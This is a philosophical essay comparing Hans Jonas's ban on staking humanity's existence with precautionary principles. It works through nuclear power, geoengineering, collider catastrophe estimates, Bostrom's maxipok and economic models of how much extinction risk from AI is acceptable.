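Regulators rarely speak of maximin, but many have adopted a precautionary principle. The principle goes back to the *Vorsorgeprinzip* of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, when Jonas was writing his book. Governments endorsed one version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, and a meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote a stronger one, the Wingspread Statement, in 1998. Neil Manson, whose analysis Turner and Hartzell build on, found that every version combines a kind of harm, a level of knowledge and a remedy. Jonas's priority rule also has these three parts.

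| Rule | Harm | Level of knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | A threat without full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect | Take precautionary measures, and make those who propose the activity prove it safe |
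| Gardiner's core principle | Outcomes that people can't accept | A realistic possibility without reliable probabilities | Choose the least bad worst outcome, provided that the gains forgone matter little |
| Jonas's priority rule | Loss of humanity's existence or essence | A founded forecast | Give the bad forecast more weight than the good one |

Jonas's rule requires a much greater harm than the Rio and Wingspread texts do. A laboratory leak that could kill ten thousand people would call for precaution under the Wingspread Statement, but Jonas's rule wouldn't apply unless the leak threatened humanity as a whole. He left smaller dangers to existing ethics.

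Some scholars credit Jonas with the precautionary principle. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, disagrees, although he grants that Jonas's ethics and the principle are similar in spirit. For example, both apply to public policy, and the principle's German name, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, comes from *Vorsorge*, which means care in advance. But Jonas never used the word *Vorsorgeprinzip* and wrote instead of *Vorsicht*, or caution.

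Guillaume contrasts Jonas with the precautionary principle mainly on uncertainty. A regulator who bans a pesticide as a precaution treats the ban as provisional. She expects to lift or tighten it as she learns more, and has a reason to commission research that would make it unnecessary. Jonas, as Guillaume reads him, thinks nobody will ever resolve the uncertainty about technology's distant effects. He turns to metaphysics for the certainty that science can't provide, and derives from it an absolute duty to the future. Under that duty, a worst case requires action if it is merely possible, however improbable.

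Guillaume prefers Jonas's principle to the precautionary principle, which he thinks is too weak for the dangers at issue, partly because economic considerations moderate it. He even sees in the precautionary principle a subtle form of the belief that people can master nature, although it is presented as a criticism of that belief. But he admits that nobody has worked out how a democracy would put Jonas's principle into practice.

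The contrast holds for the duty itself but is overstated for its application. Jonas's rule against staking humanity doesn't change when science improves, but research can sometimes show whether a particular project puts humanity at stake, as it did when calculations convinced the atomic physicists that their bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Jonas himself asked for a science of long-range prediction, which would have little point if nobody could learn from it. So a government can treat the duty as absolute and still review its decisions, for example by lifting a ban on the bacterium once scientists have shown that its genes can't spread. If the uncertainty persists, so does the ban, whereas a regulator under the Rio Declaration would have to keep asking whether the ban was worth its cost.

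### Catastrophe on both sides

The best-known objection to precaution is that precautions can be dangerous too. If every option might end in disaster, a rule that forbids any option that might do so forbids everything.

Manson directs this objection at what he calls the "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. He adapts the rival-god objection to Pascal's wager, arguing that, for all anyone knows, a precaution could also lead to catastrophe. A ban on the bacterium might set off a famine, a war and finally the end of humanity. Manson doesn't have to show that this is likely, because the principle requires only that a catastrophe be possible.

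Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, uses ordinary dangers to criticise a strong version of the precautionary principle. This version requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He concludes that it is paralysing, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". Strict testing rules protect patients from harmful new drugs but delay drugs that would save others. When a government bans asbestos, people use substitutes that may also be dangerous. Spending on regulation can also lead to deaths, because people tend to die younger when they have less money.

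All three problems can arise in a single case. In the early 2000s, American officials debated lowering the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The lower limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save anywhere from six to more than a hundred lives a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that water companies would close and people would dig wells containing far more arsenic. Some estimates, which other researchers dispute, imply that spending $200 million could itself cause thirty or forty deaths.

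Sunstein's objection works well against a rule that applies to every possible harm. But most of his examples, such as the choice between the old and new limits for arsenic, don't apply to Jonas because they don't involve a threat to humanity's survival. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall similarly replies that most precautionary principles concern severe dangers, not just any risk. Sunstein later proposed a principle that applies only to catastrophes.

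Nuclear power is a harder case for Jonas. He counted reactors among the apocalyptic dangers, but a country without them is likely to burn more coal and gas, which warms the planet. If forecasts of catastrophe are well founded for both courses, the priority rule requires the government to avoid both.

### Nuclear power against a warming climate

Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes answers most of Manson's objection, because it lets a government ignore outcomes that are merely logically possible. Anyone who wants to count a war that follows a ban on the bacterium has to explain how each step could happen.

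Turner and Hartzell warn that the precautionary principle's threshold of evidence is difficult to set. A very low threshold makes every activity count as a threat, while a very high one requires so much evidence that the principle no longer helps when science is uncertain. Jonas's founded forecast falls between the two, since it requires a credible sequence of events but not a probability.

Under this threshold, reactors are more dangerous for their role in spreading nuclear weapons than for their accidents. The accident at Chernobyl in 1986 forced hundreds of thousands of people from their homes and left land where nobody is allowed to live, but even several such accidents wouldn't threaten humanity as a whole. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. If more countries acquire bombs this way, a war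 that destroys civilisation becomes easier to start.

Burning coal and gas also has a founded path to disaster. If people keep doing it, the planet may warm by several degrees, and nobody can rule out much more warming from thawing ground and dying forests. Harvests could fail on several continents at once, and hungry, well-armed countries might go to war. Most climate scientists don't predict extinction, but each step in this long sequence is compatible with what they know.

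So both forecasts pass the test, and the threshold alone doesn't decide between them. Steel makes the general point that a minimum standard of evidence can't prevent contradictory advice if the harms of the precaution also meet the standard. He also rejects Per Sandin's proposal to consider only the danger that prompted the decision. A surgeon may give antibiotics to prevent an infection, but doctors who set the policy for all operations would be foolish to ignore resistant bacteria just because infections were their original concern.

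The next reply to Sunstein's charge of paralysis is to compare the worst cases of all the options, which works best where those cases differ in kind. Catriona McKinnon, a political philosopher, compares two bad outcomes of climate policy. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", people pay for precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. In "Methane Nightmare", they take no precautions, and the Earth becomes nearly uninhabitable. People who wasted money can recover, so the possibility of waste doesn't cancel out the possibility of ruin. The charge of paralysis therefore fails wherever precaution costs only money, unless it costs so much that societies collapse.

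For nuclear power, the worst cases of using it and of giving it up are about equally terrible, so a government has to ask how much each option changes the chance of disaster. Closing a reactor in a country that already has nuclear weapons, or that admits international inspectors, hardly reduces the danger of nuclear war, but replacing the reactor's electricity with coal certainly adds to warming. Building a first reactor in a country whose rulers want a bomb could be much more dangerous. This suggests keeping existing reactors in stable countries at least until the coal plants have closed, and being much more careful about new ones elsewhere. By this standard, Germany closed its power stations in the wrong order when it shut its last three reactors in April 2023 while still burning coal.

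The answer also depends on what else is available. Sunstein noted in 2002 that solar power might replace both coal and uranium, but he doubted that it was feasible and affordable. The cost of solar electricity fell by roughly 90% between 2010 and the early 2020s, so many governments now have a third option that they lacked when he wrote. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, reducing the damage and preparing to repair it, all of which can be precautions. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* reports an argument by Read and colleagues that precaution can also mean doing more research or choosing one technology over another. A government that seems to face two catastrophes may therefore have a duty to look for a third option first.

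None of this comes directly from the priority rule. It requires at least a rough comparison of probabilities, and the wager ban also reduces to such a comparison when every course endangers humanity. Jonas's rules still affect the result, because they forbid the government to accept a greater danger to humanity for cheaper electricity.

### Choosing steps that people can take back

Another reply to Sunstein is to prefer options that can be reversed. This is close to Collingridge's advice to choose technologies that can be corrected later, and it suits Jonas's concern with irreparable mistakes. Sunstein himself says that gathering information is sometimes far better than responding to the worst case, and a reversible step gives a government time to gather it without committing itself.

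Proposals to cool the planet on purpose show how difficult this can be. Aircraft could spray sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, where it forms tiny particles that reflect sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did this naturally and cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or two. Because the particles fall out quickly, spraying looks easy to reverse.

But suppose governments spray aerosols for fifty years while greenhouse gases keep accumulating. If a war or an economic collapse then stops the spraying, decades of masked warming could arrive within ten or twenty years, faster than farmers or forests could adapt. Governments can stop the programme safely in its first year but may not be able to in its fiftieth. Jonas's remark that people are free at the first step and slaves at the later ones fits this case better than most.

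A government should therefore insist on reversibility before people come to depend on the spraying. It might allow small experiments, but allow a full programme only while emissions are falling fast enough that it could wind the spraying down. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because warming is itself partly irreversible. If warming threatened to become catastrophic within a few years, a government might have to choose between two irreversible courses.

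### Whether abstaining is safe

In the bacterium table, banning the bacterium is worth 0 in every state. Much of the case for precaution depends on having an option like this, in which nothing terrible can happen. If fertiliser production were about to fail and the world faced a fatal famine, the ban could also lead to an outcome worth −10,000, and maximin would no longer favour a simple ban.

Turner and Hartzell remark that "Even abstinence has a cost." Jonas knows this, since he accepts that people may have to give up great hopes, but he seems to assume that the sacrifice will always be bearable. Sunstein would attribute such confidence partly to a belief that nature is benign, which leads people to think that danger comes mostly from human intervention. He also suggests loss aversion as a cause, the tendency to mind losing what one has more than missing an equal gain.

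But Jonas doesn't think the present way of life is safe, and when he recommends restraint, he often means that people should do less of what they are already doing. He assumes that this restraint won't itself destroy them. For many new technologies, that assumption is reasonable, even if nature isn't benign. Human beings have lived for some 300,000 years without the bacterium, so they can probably manage without it for a while longer.

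The same reasoning doesn't apply to technologies that people already depend on. Billions of people eat food grown with synthetic fertiliser, and a government that abolished it as a precaution would cause a famine. The reasoning is also weaker when circumstances are changing. Past survival without artificial cooling is weak evidence that people can do without it on a planet warmer than any human society has known.

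Some defenders of precaution argue that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so people who abstain are less to blame. Steel answers that a regulation is also a government act, and the officials who issue it cause any harm it does. Jonas couldn't use the defenders' argument anyway, because he refuses to treat doing nothing as innocent.

The philosopher Simon Caney deals with the problem more openly in his rule for climate policy. If a course of action could plausibly violate people's basic rights, he argues, governments must treat the violation as though it were certain, which is very close to Jonas's "as if certain". But the rule applies only if another course doesn't put basic rights at risk. Caney thinks rich countries have one, because they can cut emissions without losing any basic rights of their own.

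Jonas could adopt a similar condition. The priority rule would then apply fully where people can refuse a technology without endangering humanity, as they can with most proposals to redesign human beings. A government without that option would have to compare the dangers of acting with those of holding back, using the best probability estimates it could get.

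## Whether any chance of human extinction is acceptable

The wager ban forbids staking the existence of humanity. Read literally, it rules out a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction as firmly as an even chance, and it is hard to think of an action that carries no chance at all. Physicists have had to decide how small a chance of catastrophe to accept, because it seemed for a while that some of their experiments might destroy the Earth.

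### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, some physicists feared that the heat of an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere by making the nitrogen in the air fuse. The energy released would heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread around the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 summary of the calculations by three Manhattan Project scientists, who found that such a reaction was unlikely to sustain itself at any temperature.

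The scientists compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. A fire spreads only if the gain is faster, and the losses are large because hot electrons give off radiation that escapes through the transparent air. Even when the scientists assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than seemed plausible, the losses exceeded the gains. The margin shrank to a factor of about 1.6 as the temperature rose, but only a bomb much bigger than any then planned could heat enough air to that temperature.

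Arthur Compton would rather have accepted Nazi rule than run the chance of ending mankind, but he still considered a small enough chance acceptable. According to Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped the project if the chance of global catastrophe was above three in a million. He said the calculated chance was slightly lower.

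Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, couldn't see how any calculation had produced the figure of three in a million, so he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". The figure is therefore not evidence of the bomb's actual risk. But Compton never corrected Buck's account, and Kent infers that Compton did consider three in a million roughly the limit of acceptable risk.

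About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. A three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war killed on an average day. Someone who weighs only expected deaths could easily agree with Compton. Jonas could not agree, because the exception he makes for a statesman in an emergency does not cover risks to humanity as a whole. Both men think losing to Hitler would be better than ending mankind, but only Compton would go ahead if the probability of ending it were low enough.

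### Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. The physicist Frank Wilczek had mentioned in *Scientific American* that such collisions might produce "strangelets". He called a disaster "not plausible", but *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that questions about the machine's safety soon spread through the media.

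A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract an atomic nucleus, absorb it, grow, and repeat the process until it had turned the planet into a ball about a hundred metres in radius. Brookhaven asked physicists to review this and other fears. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues gave theoretical reasons why each step was unlikely in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They also pointed to the Moon, which cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years without turning it into strange matter.

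Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in the argument from the Moon. Any strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move so fast that it would break up, but one made in a collider, where two nuclei meet head-on, might be left almost at rest and survive. They therefore turned to cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into star-forming gas and later make the stars explode, but astronomers see only a few stellar explosions per galaxy in a thousand years. From this they calculated that the danger from RHIC was at most about two in a billion per year, and concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

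Kent objected that the conclusion doesn't follow. If the yearly danger really were two in a billion, the chance of getting through 500 million years would be about 37 per cent. For the planned ten years, the limit is one in 50 million. With six billion people then alive, this gives

6,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

Most people don't notice a one-in-50-million risk to themselves, which Kent compares to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. But he thinks that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that most people consider an uncertain catastrophe at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number of lives. Alvaro De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

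Kent says that 120 is a ceiling. The true danger may be zero, as he thinks it is if current theory is right. But someone who relies on the limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the danger were as high as the limit allows. Jaffe and colleagues first described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they withdrew the remark, declined to say what limit would be acceptable, and rested their case on physical theory.

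For Jonas, the calculation would leave out most of the loss, because it counts the end of humanity as six billion deaths and adds nothing for the end of the species. Kent also recognizes this omission and calls the result a minimum.

When the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was almost ready, its operator, CERN, commissioned its own safety review. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic-ray collisions across the visible universe have already equalled about 10³¹ LHC programmes, yet stars still exist. They concluded that the machine posed "no conceivable danger" and gave no probability. Four of the five worked at CERN. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, later gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

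### When the safety argument may be wrong

A probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ sounds as good as zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should accept it at face value. A calculation gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability of disaster itself, we have to add the case in which the argument is flawed:

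P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the catastrophe would happen. The possibility of a flaw then adds to the overall probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. The overall probability would be practically the same if the report had said 10⁻⁴⁰.

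Assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would have to be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Nuclear physicists have also made serious mistakes. In 1954, eight years after the reassuring summary about the atmosphere, bomb designers from the same laboratory expected a test at Bikini Atoll to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out reactions of lithium-7.

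The argument for RHIC also turned out to have a flaw, which Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), when RHIC had been running for five years. People can only ever find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that planets are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct for this by using how late the Earth formed compared with other planets, and they estimated the danger at less than one in a trillion per year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replied that this correction was also wrong, and that planetary catastrophe risks "cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date."

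The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. Plenty of bad arguments have true conclusions, and a strangelet would still need several unlikely properties to cause a disaster even if the physicists had miscounted exploding stars. Someone could reasonably put this chance at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, but the conclusion that the risk is acceptable would then rest on that judgement, which the safety report did nothing to support. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues show that even with a tolerance of 1,000 expected deaths and only one chance in 10,000 of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent for the risk to be acceptable. They point out that nobody had argued that it was this low, without claiming that it is higher.

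Several independent arguments can give assurance that a single precise one can't, because each can cover part of the case in which another fails. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any tiny black holes the LHC made would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have left similar ones stuck inside the Earth, which has survived. If they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

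Jonas thought that predicting the effects of a technology takes more science than making the technology. Ord and colleagues state that worry more exactly, and it affects his own method. If his ban on wagering humanity's existence required proof that the chance of extinction is zero, no scientist could ever provide it.

### A small risk taken many times

A hundred gambles that each carry a 1 per cent chance of extinction leave humanity about a 37 per cent chance of survival, the same as if RHIC ran for 500 million years at the upper limit of its estimated extinction risk. People who judge each gamble separately may never notice the combined risk, because each gamble looks acceptable by itself.

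Maximising expected value does not always rule out repeated gambles with extinction. Suppose that each gamble carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction but makes life permanently 2 per cent better if humanity survives. Taking one multiplies the expected value of the future by 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01, so someone who wants the highest expected value accepts every time.

| Gambles taken | Chance that humanity survives | How good life is if it does | Expected value |
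|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 37% | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 23,000 | about 400 million | about 17,000 |

By the thousandth gamble the average is enormous, but it comes entirely from the one history in 23,000 in which anyone survives. The average would be a sensible guide if we had 23,000 separate worlds instead of one.

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and several co-authors argued in 2014 that ruin differs in kind from other losses. An investor who loses half his money can recover and learn from the loss, and his gains and losses even out over time. If he is ruined, he cannot keep investing, so later gains can't make up for the loss. They would therefore keep ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harms that stay local, and apply a strict precautionary principle to those that could ruin everyone.

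Jonas doesn't make this calculation, but it supports him on one point, his objection to staking something irreplaceable in order to improve it. Good odds on each gamble don't fully answer that objection, because the risks add up when people keep gambling. The calculation doesn't show that the acceptable risk is zero, though. If people took a 1 per cent risk of extinction once, then half a per cent, then a quarter, and so on forever, humanity would keep about a 98 per cent chance of surviving them all. The total risk over time is what matters, and risks already taken can't be undone. If that total must stay under a limit, each generation that adds to it leaves less room for later generations, who had no say.

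The result also depends on life getting better without limit. If there is a ceiling on how good life can be, even someone who maximises expected value will refuse the gambles once people get close enough to it.

### Bostrom on delay and danger

Nick Bostrom criticises Jonas as a conservative, but he wants to give extinction nearly as much weight as Jonas does. He begins *Astronomical Waste* by arguing that advanced technology could support a vast number of happy lives around other stars, and that every year of delay means some of those lives never happen. This seems to be a reason to develop the technology quickly.

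The universe will remain habitable for a very long time. If a good future lasted a billion years, a delay of ten million years would remove 1 per cent of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain as much. Someone who wants the greatest total happiness should therefore accept a delay of millions of years for a small gain in safety, and should never give up safety to make progress a few years sooner.

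Bostrom later turned this into a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok", which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes. Under this rule, people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as either extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a desirable future.

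These two kinds of catastrophe resemble Jonas's existence and essence, and both men advise going slowly when speed is dangerous. But they want to protect different things. Bostrom worries about losing an immense future, and he has also counted a permanent halt in technological development as an existential catastrophe. A humanity that lived modestly on one planet for as long as the Sun allowed would have failed by his standard. Jonas would be satisfied with it, provided people could still take responsibility for one another.

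Bostrom's rule also sets a goal, whereas Jonas's ban limits what people may do. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) show how pursuing a single goal can favour the worse option. They imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but would lock in authoritarian rule and make the whole future 5 per cent worse. Maxipok favours this government, even though, if a good future is worth 100, the status quo is worth 99 and the government 95.

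The example depends on treating the loss of freedom as small. If authoritarian rule permanently destroyed people's capacity for responsibility, Jonas would call it a loss of essence, and Bostrom could also call it a catastrophe. If it left that capacity intact, Jonas would probably have to agree with Bostrom, because he says our first responsibility is to ensure that there is a future humanity at all. MacAskill and Assadi would let people leave a 1 per cent risk of extinction in place for the sake of a better future, which is the sort of trade Jonas forbids.

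### What Jones's model accepts

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk of extinction a society should accept from artificial intelligence (AI) if the same technology makes it very rich.

In Jones's simpler model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies. Jones calls the 1 per cent made up, and he chose a very high growth rate to favour AI. He uses the prices economists put on small risks of death to value a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. The expected loss from one more year of AI is then 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of a year's consumption, while the gain is 10 per cent, so society should continue. As people get richer, they value their lives more highly compared with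 extra consumption, and they should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

In Jones's model, how long society runs the AI depends on how quickly extra wealth stops mattering, which he expresses as a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption does people the same amount of good, however rich they are. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer, and accepts a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the benefits of wealth level off towards a ceiling, and society stops after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having accepted a 4 per cent chance. If γ is 3, it accepts a 2 per cent chance. If the yearly danger is 2 per cent instead of 1, the first year's risk is already as bad as losing 12 per cent of consumption, so nobody should switch the AI on at all.

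In his second model, the risk of extinction occurs only once, at the start, and AI can lengthen lives by halving the death rate. The table gives the largest such risk that society should accept.

| | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

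Jones finds the results for γ near 1 unappealing, and most economists use higher values. With those values, his model gives results surprisingly close to Jonas's view. Jonas argued that an improvement is a finite gain, while the loss of humanity would be infinite. Jones doesn't assume an infinite loss, but with γ at 3, even unlimited wealth isn't worth a 3 per cent risk of extinction.

The agreement grows as people give more weight to the future. For unlimited wealth without longer lives, the acceptable risk is

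1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × *v*) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × *g* / *r*),

where *v* is the value of a year of life compared with consumption, *g* is the growth rate without AI, and *r* is the rate at which the model discounts the future. With γ = 2, *v* = 6, and both *g* and *r* at 2 per cent, this is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1 per cent. If *r* is only 0.2 per cent, the result is 1/7 × 1/11, or 1.3 per cent. As *r* approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk. A society that cared about every future generation as much as its own would thus arrive at Jonas's ban by economic reasoning, at least where it stood to gain nothing but wealth.

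Longer lives reverse the result. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are measured "in the same units", years lived, and that extra years don't lose their value as extra wealth does. If what counts is the total number of years people live, doubling everyone's lifespan forever is worth up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction. If the future is discounted very little, society should accept a risk of about 90 per cent.

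Jonas rejects this. He could start from a caveat in Jones's conclusion. The model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, because each individual faces the same risk in both cases. Jones says that many people feel the two are different, and that someone who does would accept less risk. For Jonas they are different in kind, since humanity is certain to survive only the second. Kent asks whether it would be far worse if all of us died than if almost all of us did. People who answer no have little reason to accept Jonas's ban on wagering humanity's existence.

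Jonas also doubted that much longer lives would be a pure gain. In his 1972 lecture he argued that if people stopped dying, they would have to stop having children, and the world would lose the newcomers who see it for the first time. This is a weak reply to someone with cancer at forty. Halving a death rate of 1 per cent in a population of eight billion would prevent about 40 million deaths a year. If only people now alive count, a 1 per cent risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which the lower death rate would offset in two years. Jonas has to say that those 40 million people a year have no claim that could justify risking everyone, and he says something close to this when he denies that rescuing some people can justify staking humanity.

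### Figures for an acceptable risk

Jones's percentages are far above what a safety regulator would tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These limits are for accidents that kill a few people, not everyone.

Kent scales up a similar British rule for radioactive waste disposal, under which regulators don't accept a risk above one in a million per year of an event that might kill about five people. Six billion deaths would be roughly a billion times more, so a consistent policy should keep the risk of extinction well below one in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵) per year. Kent then adds the people who would never be born. If ten billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, the loss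 is ten million times greater, and the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year.

Some of those involved in the colliders preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial danger is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent finds this irrational, because an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not justify the deaths by pointing out how many people die of natural causes.

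Work on AI from the last two years hasn't brought the figures closer together. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a society that must decide whether to build a very powerful AI that might immediately destroy it. When the measure of risk aversion is 1.5 or 2, the society can tolerate almost no risk of extinction. But faster growth raises the tolerable risk, and so does more patience, because a patient society cares more about the growth that follows if the AI doesn't destroy it. In Jones's model, by contrast, patience lowers the tolerable risk unless lives get longer. Economists who start from similar assumptions can therefore disagree about whether concern for the future should make people more cautious.

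Companies have mostly avoided naming a figure for acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 4 per cent on how it sets its risk tolerance, because the company promises to keep risk at an "acceptable" level without defining the word. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that many developers look only at how much risk a new system adds to a chosen baseline. This has the same defect as judging gambles one at a time, since small increases that each look harmless can add up to a large risk.

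Estimates of the risk from AI are much larger than such limits. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI language models answered a question from a survey of AI experts, which asked how likely advances in AI are to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The answers are weak evidence about the world, because the models learned from what people have written. But if 10 per cent were right, Jones's model with γ at 2 would reject AI that only made people rich and accept AI that also halved the death rate. Every regulator's limit, and Jonas's ban, would rule out both.

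### Tiny chances of vast losses

If every chance of extinction counts, however small, absurd threats may determine ordinary decisions. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use hidden powers to kill 10²⁰ people in another world if you refuse. You think the chance that he can and will do this is one in a million billion. The expected number of deaths is still 100,000, so you should apparently hand over the wallet, and if you hesitate he can name a bigger number. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging".

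*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the larger the disaster a warning describes, the less evidence it needs to deserve attention. It considers the objection that this principle would prohibit almost everything, and replies that the problem doesn't arise for AI because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. That reply is fair for AI, but it doesn't answer the objection for disasters whose estimated probability is tiny, such as a particle collider producing strangelets that destroy the Earth.

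Ignoring every probability below some cutoff would avoid Pascal's mugging. It would also let people ignore a large danger by dividing it into small ones. If a million projects each carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of human extinction, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all.

Ord and colleagues have a better answer, addressed to people who worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody knows of a way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities cancel out. Jonas's demand for a founded forecast has much the same effect, because the mugger can't describe the steps from your wallet to the deaths, and people afraid of the pencil can't describe how dropping it would destroy the world.

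The strangelet forecast passes this test, at least at first, because its path to disaster had definite steps and none of them plainly contradicted known physics. On the strict reading of the priority rule, Brookhaven would have had to wait, though not forever, because physicists could investigate the steps one by one. If they can show that a step doesn't happen, using several arguments that wouldn't all fail for the same reason, the forecast is no longer founded. Some chance of error always remains, but like the chance attached to the pencil, it has no known path to disaster.

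This makes the ban usable. "Never stake humanity" becomes "never take a course with a known path to the end of humanity until people have closed the path". The ban is then less exact than it seemed, because scientists may disagree about whether a path is closed.

A ban also limits the influence of tiny probabilities in a way that a goal doesn't, because it only rules out certain actions and leaves people free to choose among the rest. Someone whose only aim is to reduce the risk of extinction has to consider that risk in everything he does, including whether to spend an evening with his children.

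### Three versions of the limit

The literal ban is untenable because every course of action carries some risk of extinction, and it fails outright where holding back is dangerous too. Those who want to keep part of it could accept risks below a fixed threshold, always choose the course with the lowest risk of extinction, or ban only risks taken for gain, so that humanity may be endangered only for the sake of its own survival. "Gain" has to include winning a war or curing a disease, or else Compton's three-in-a-million risk would be allowed.

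The rules give different answers in cases like these:

| Choice | Threshold of one in a million | Duty to minimise | Ban on risks taken for gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the atomic bomb, with Compton's figure taken as correct | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless an enemy's bomb would be a greater danger to humanity | Forbidden |
| Run a collider with a risk of one in 50 million | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden until physicists have closed the path |
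| Use an AI with a 2% risk that would halve the death rate | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless doing without it is more dangerous | Forbidden |
| Push aside an asteroid that has a one-in-three chance of hitting, when one push in ten makes it hit | Forbidden | Required | Allowed |

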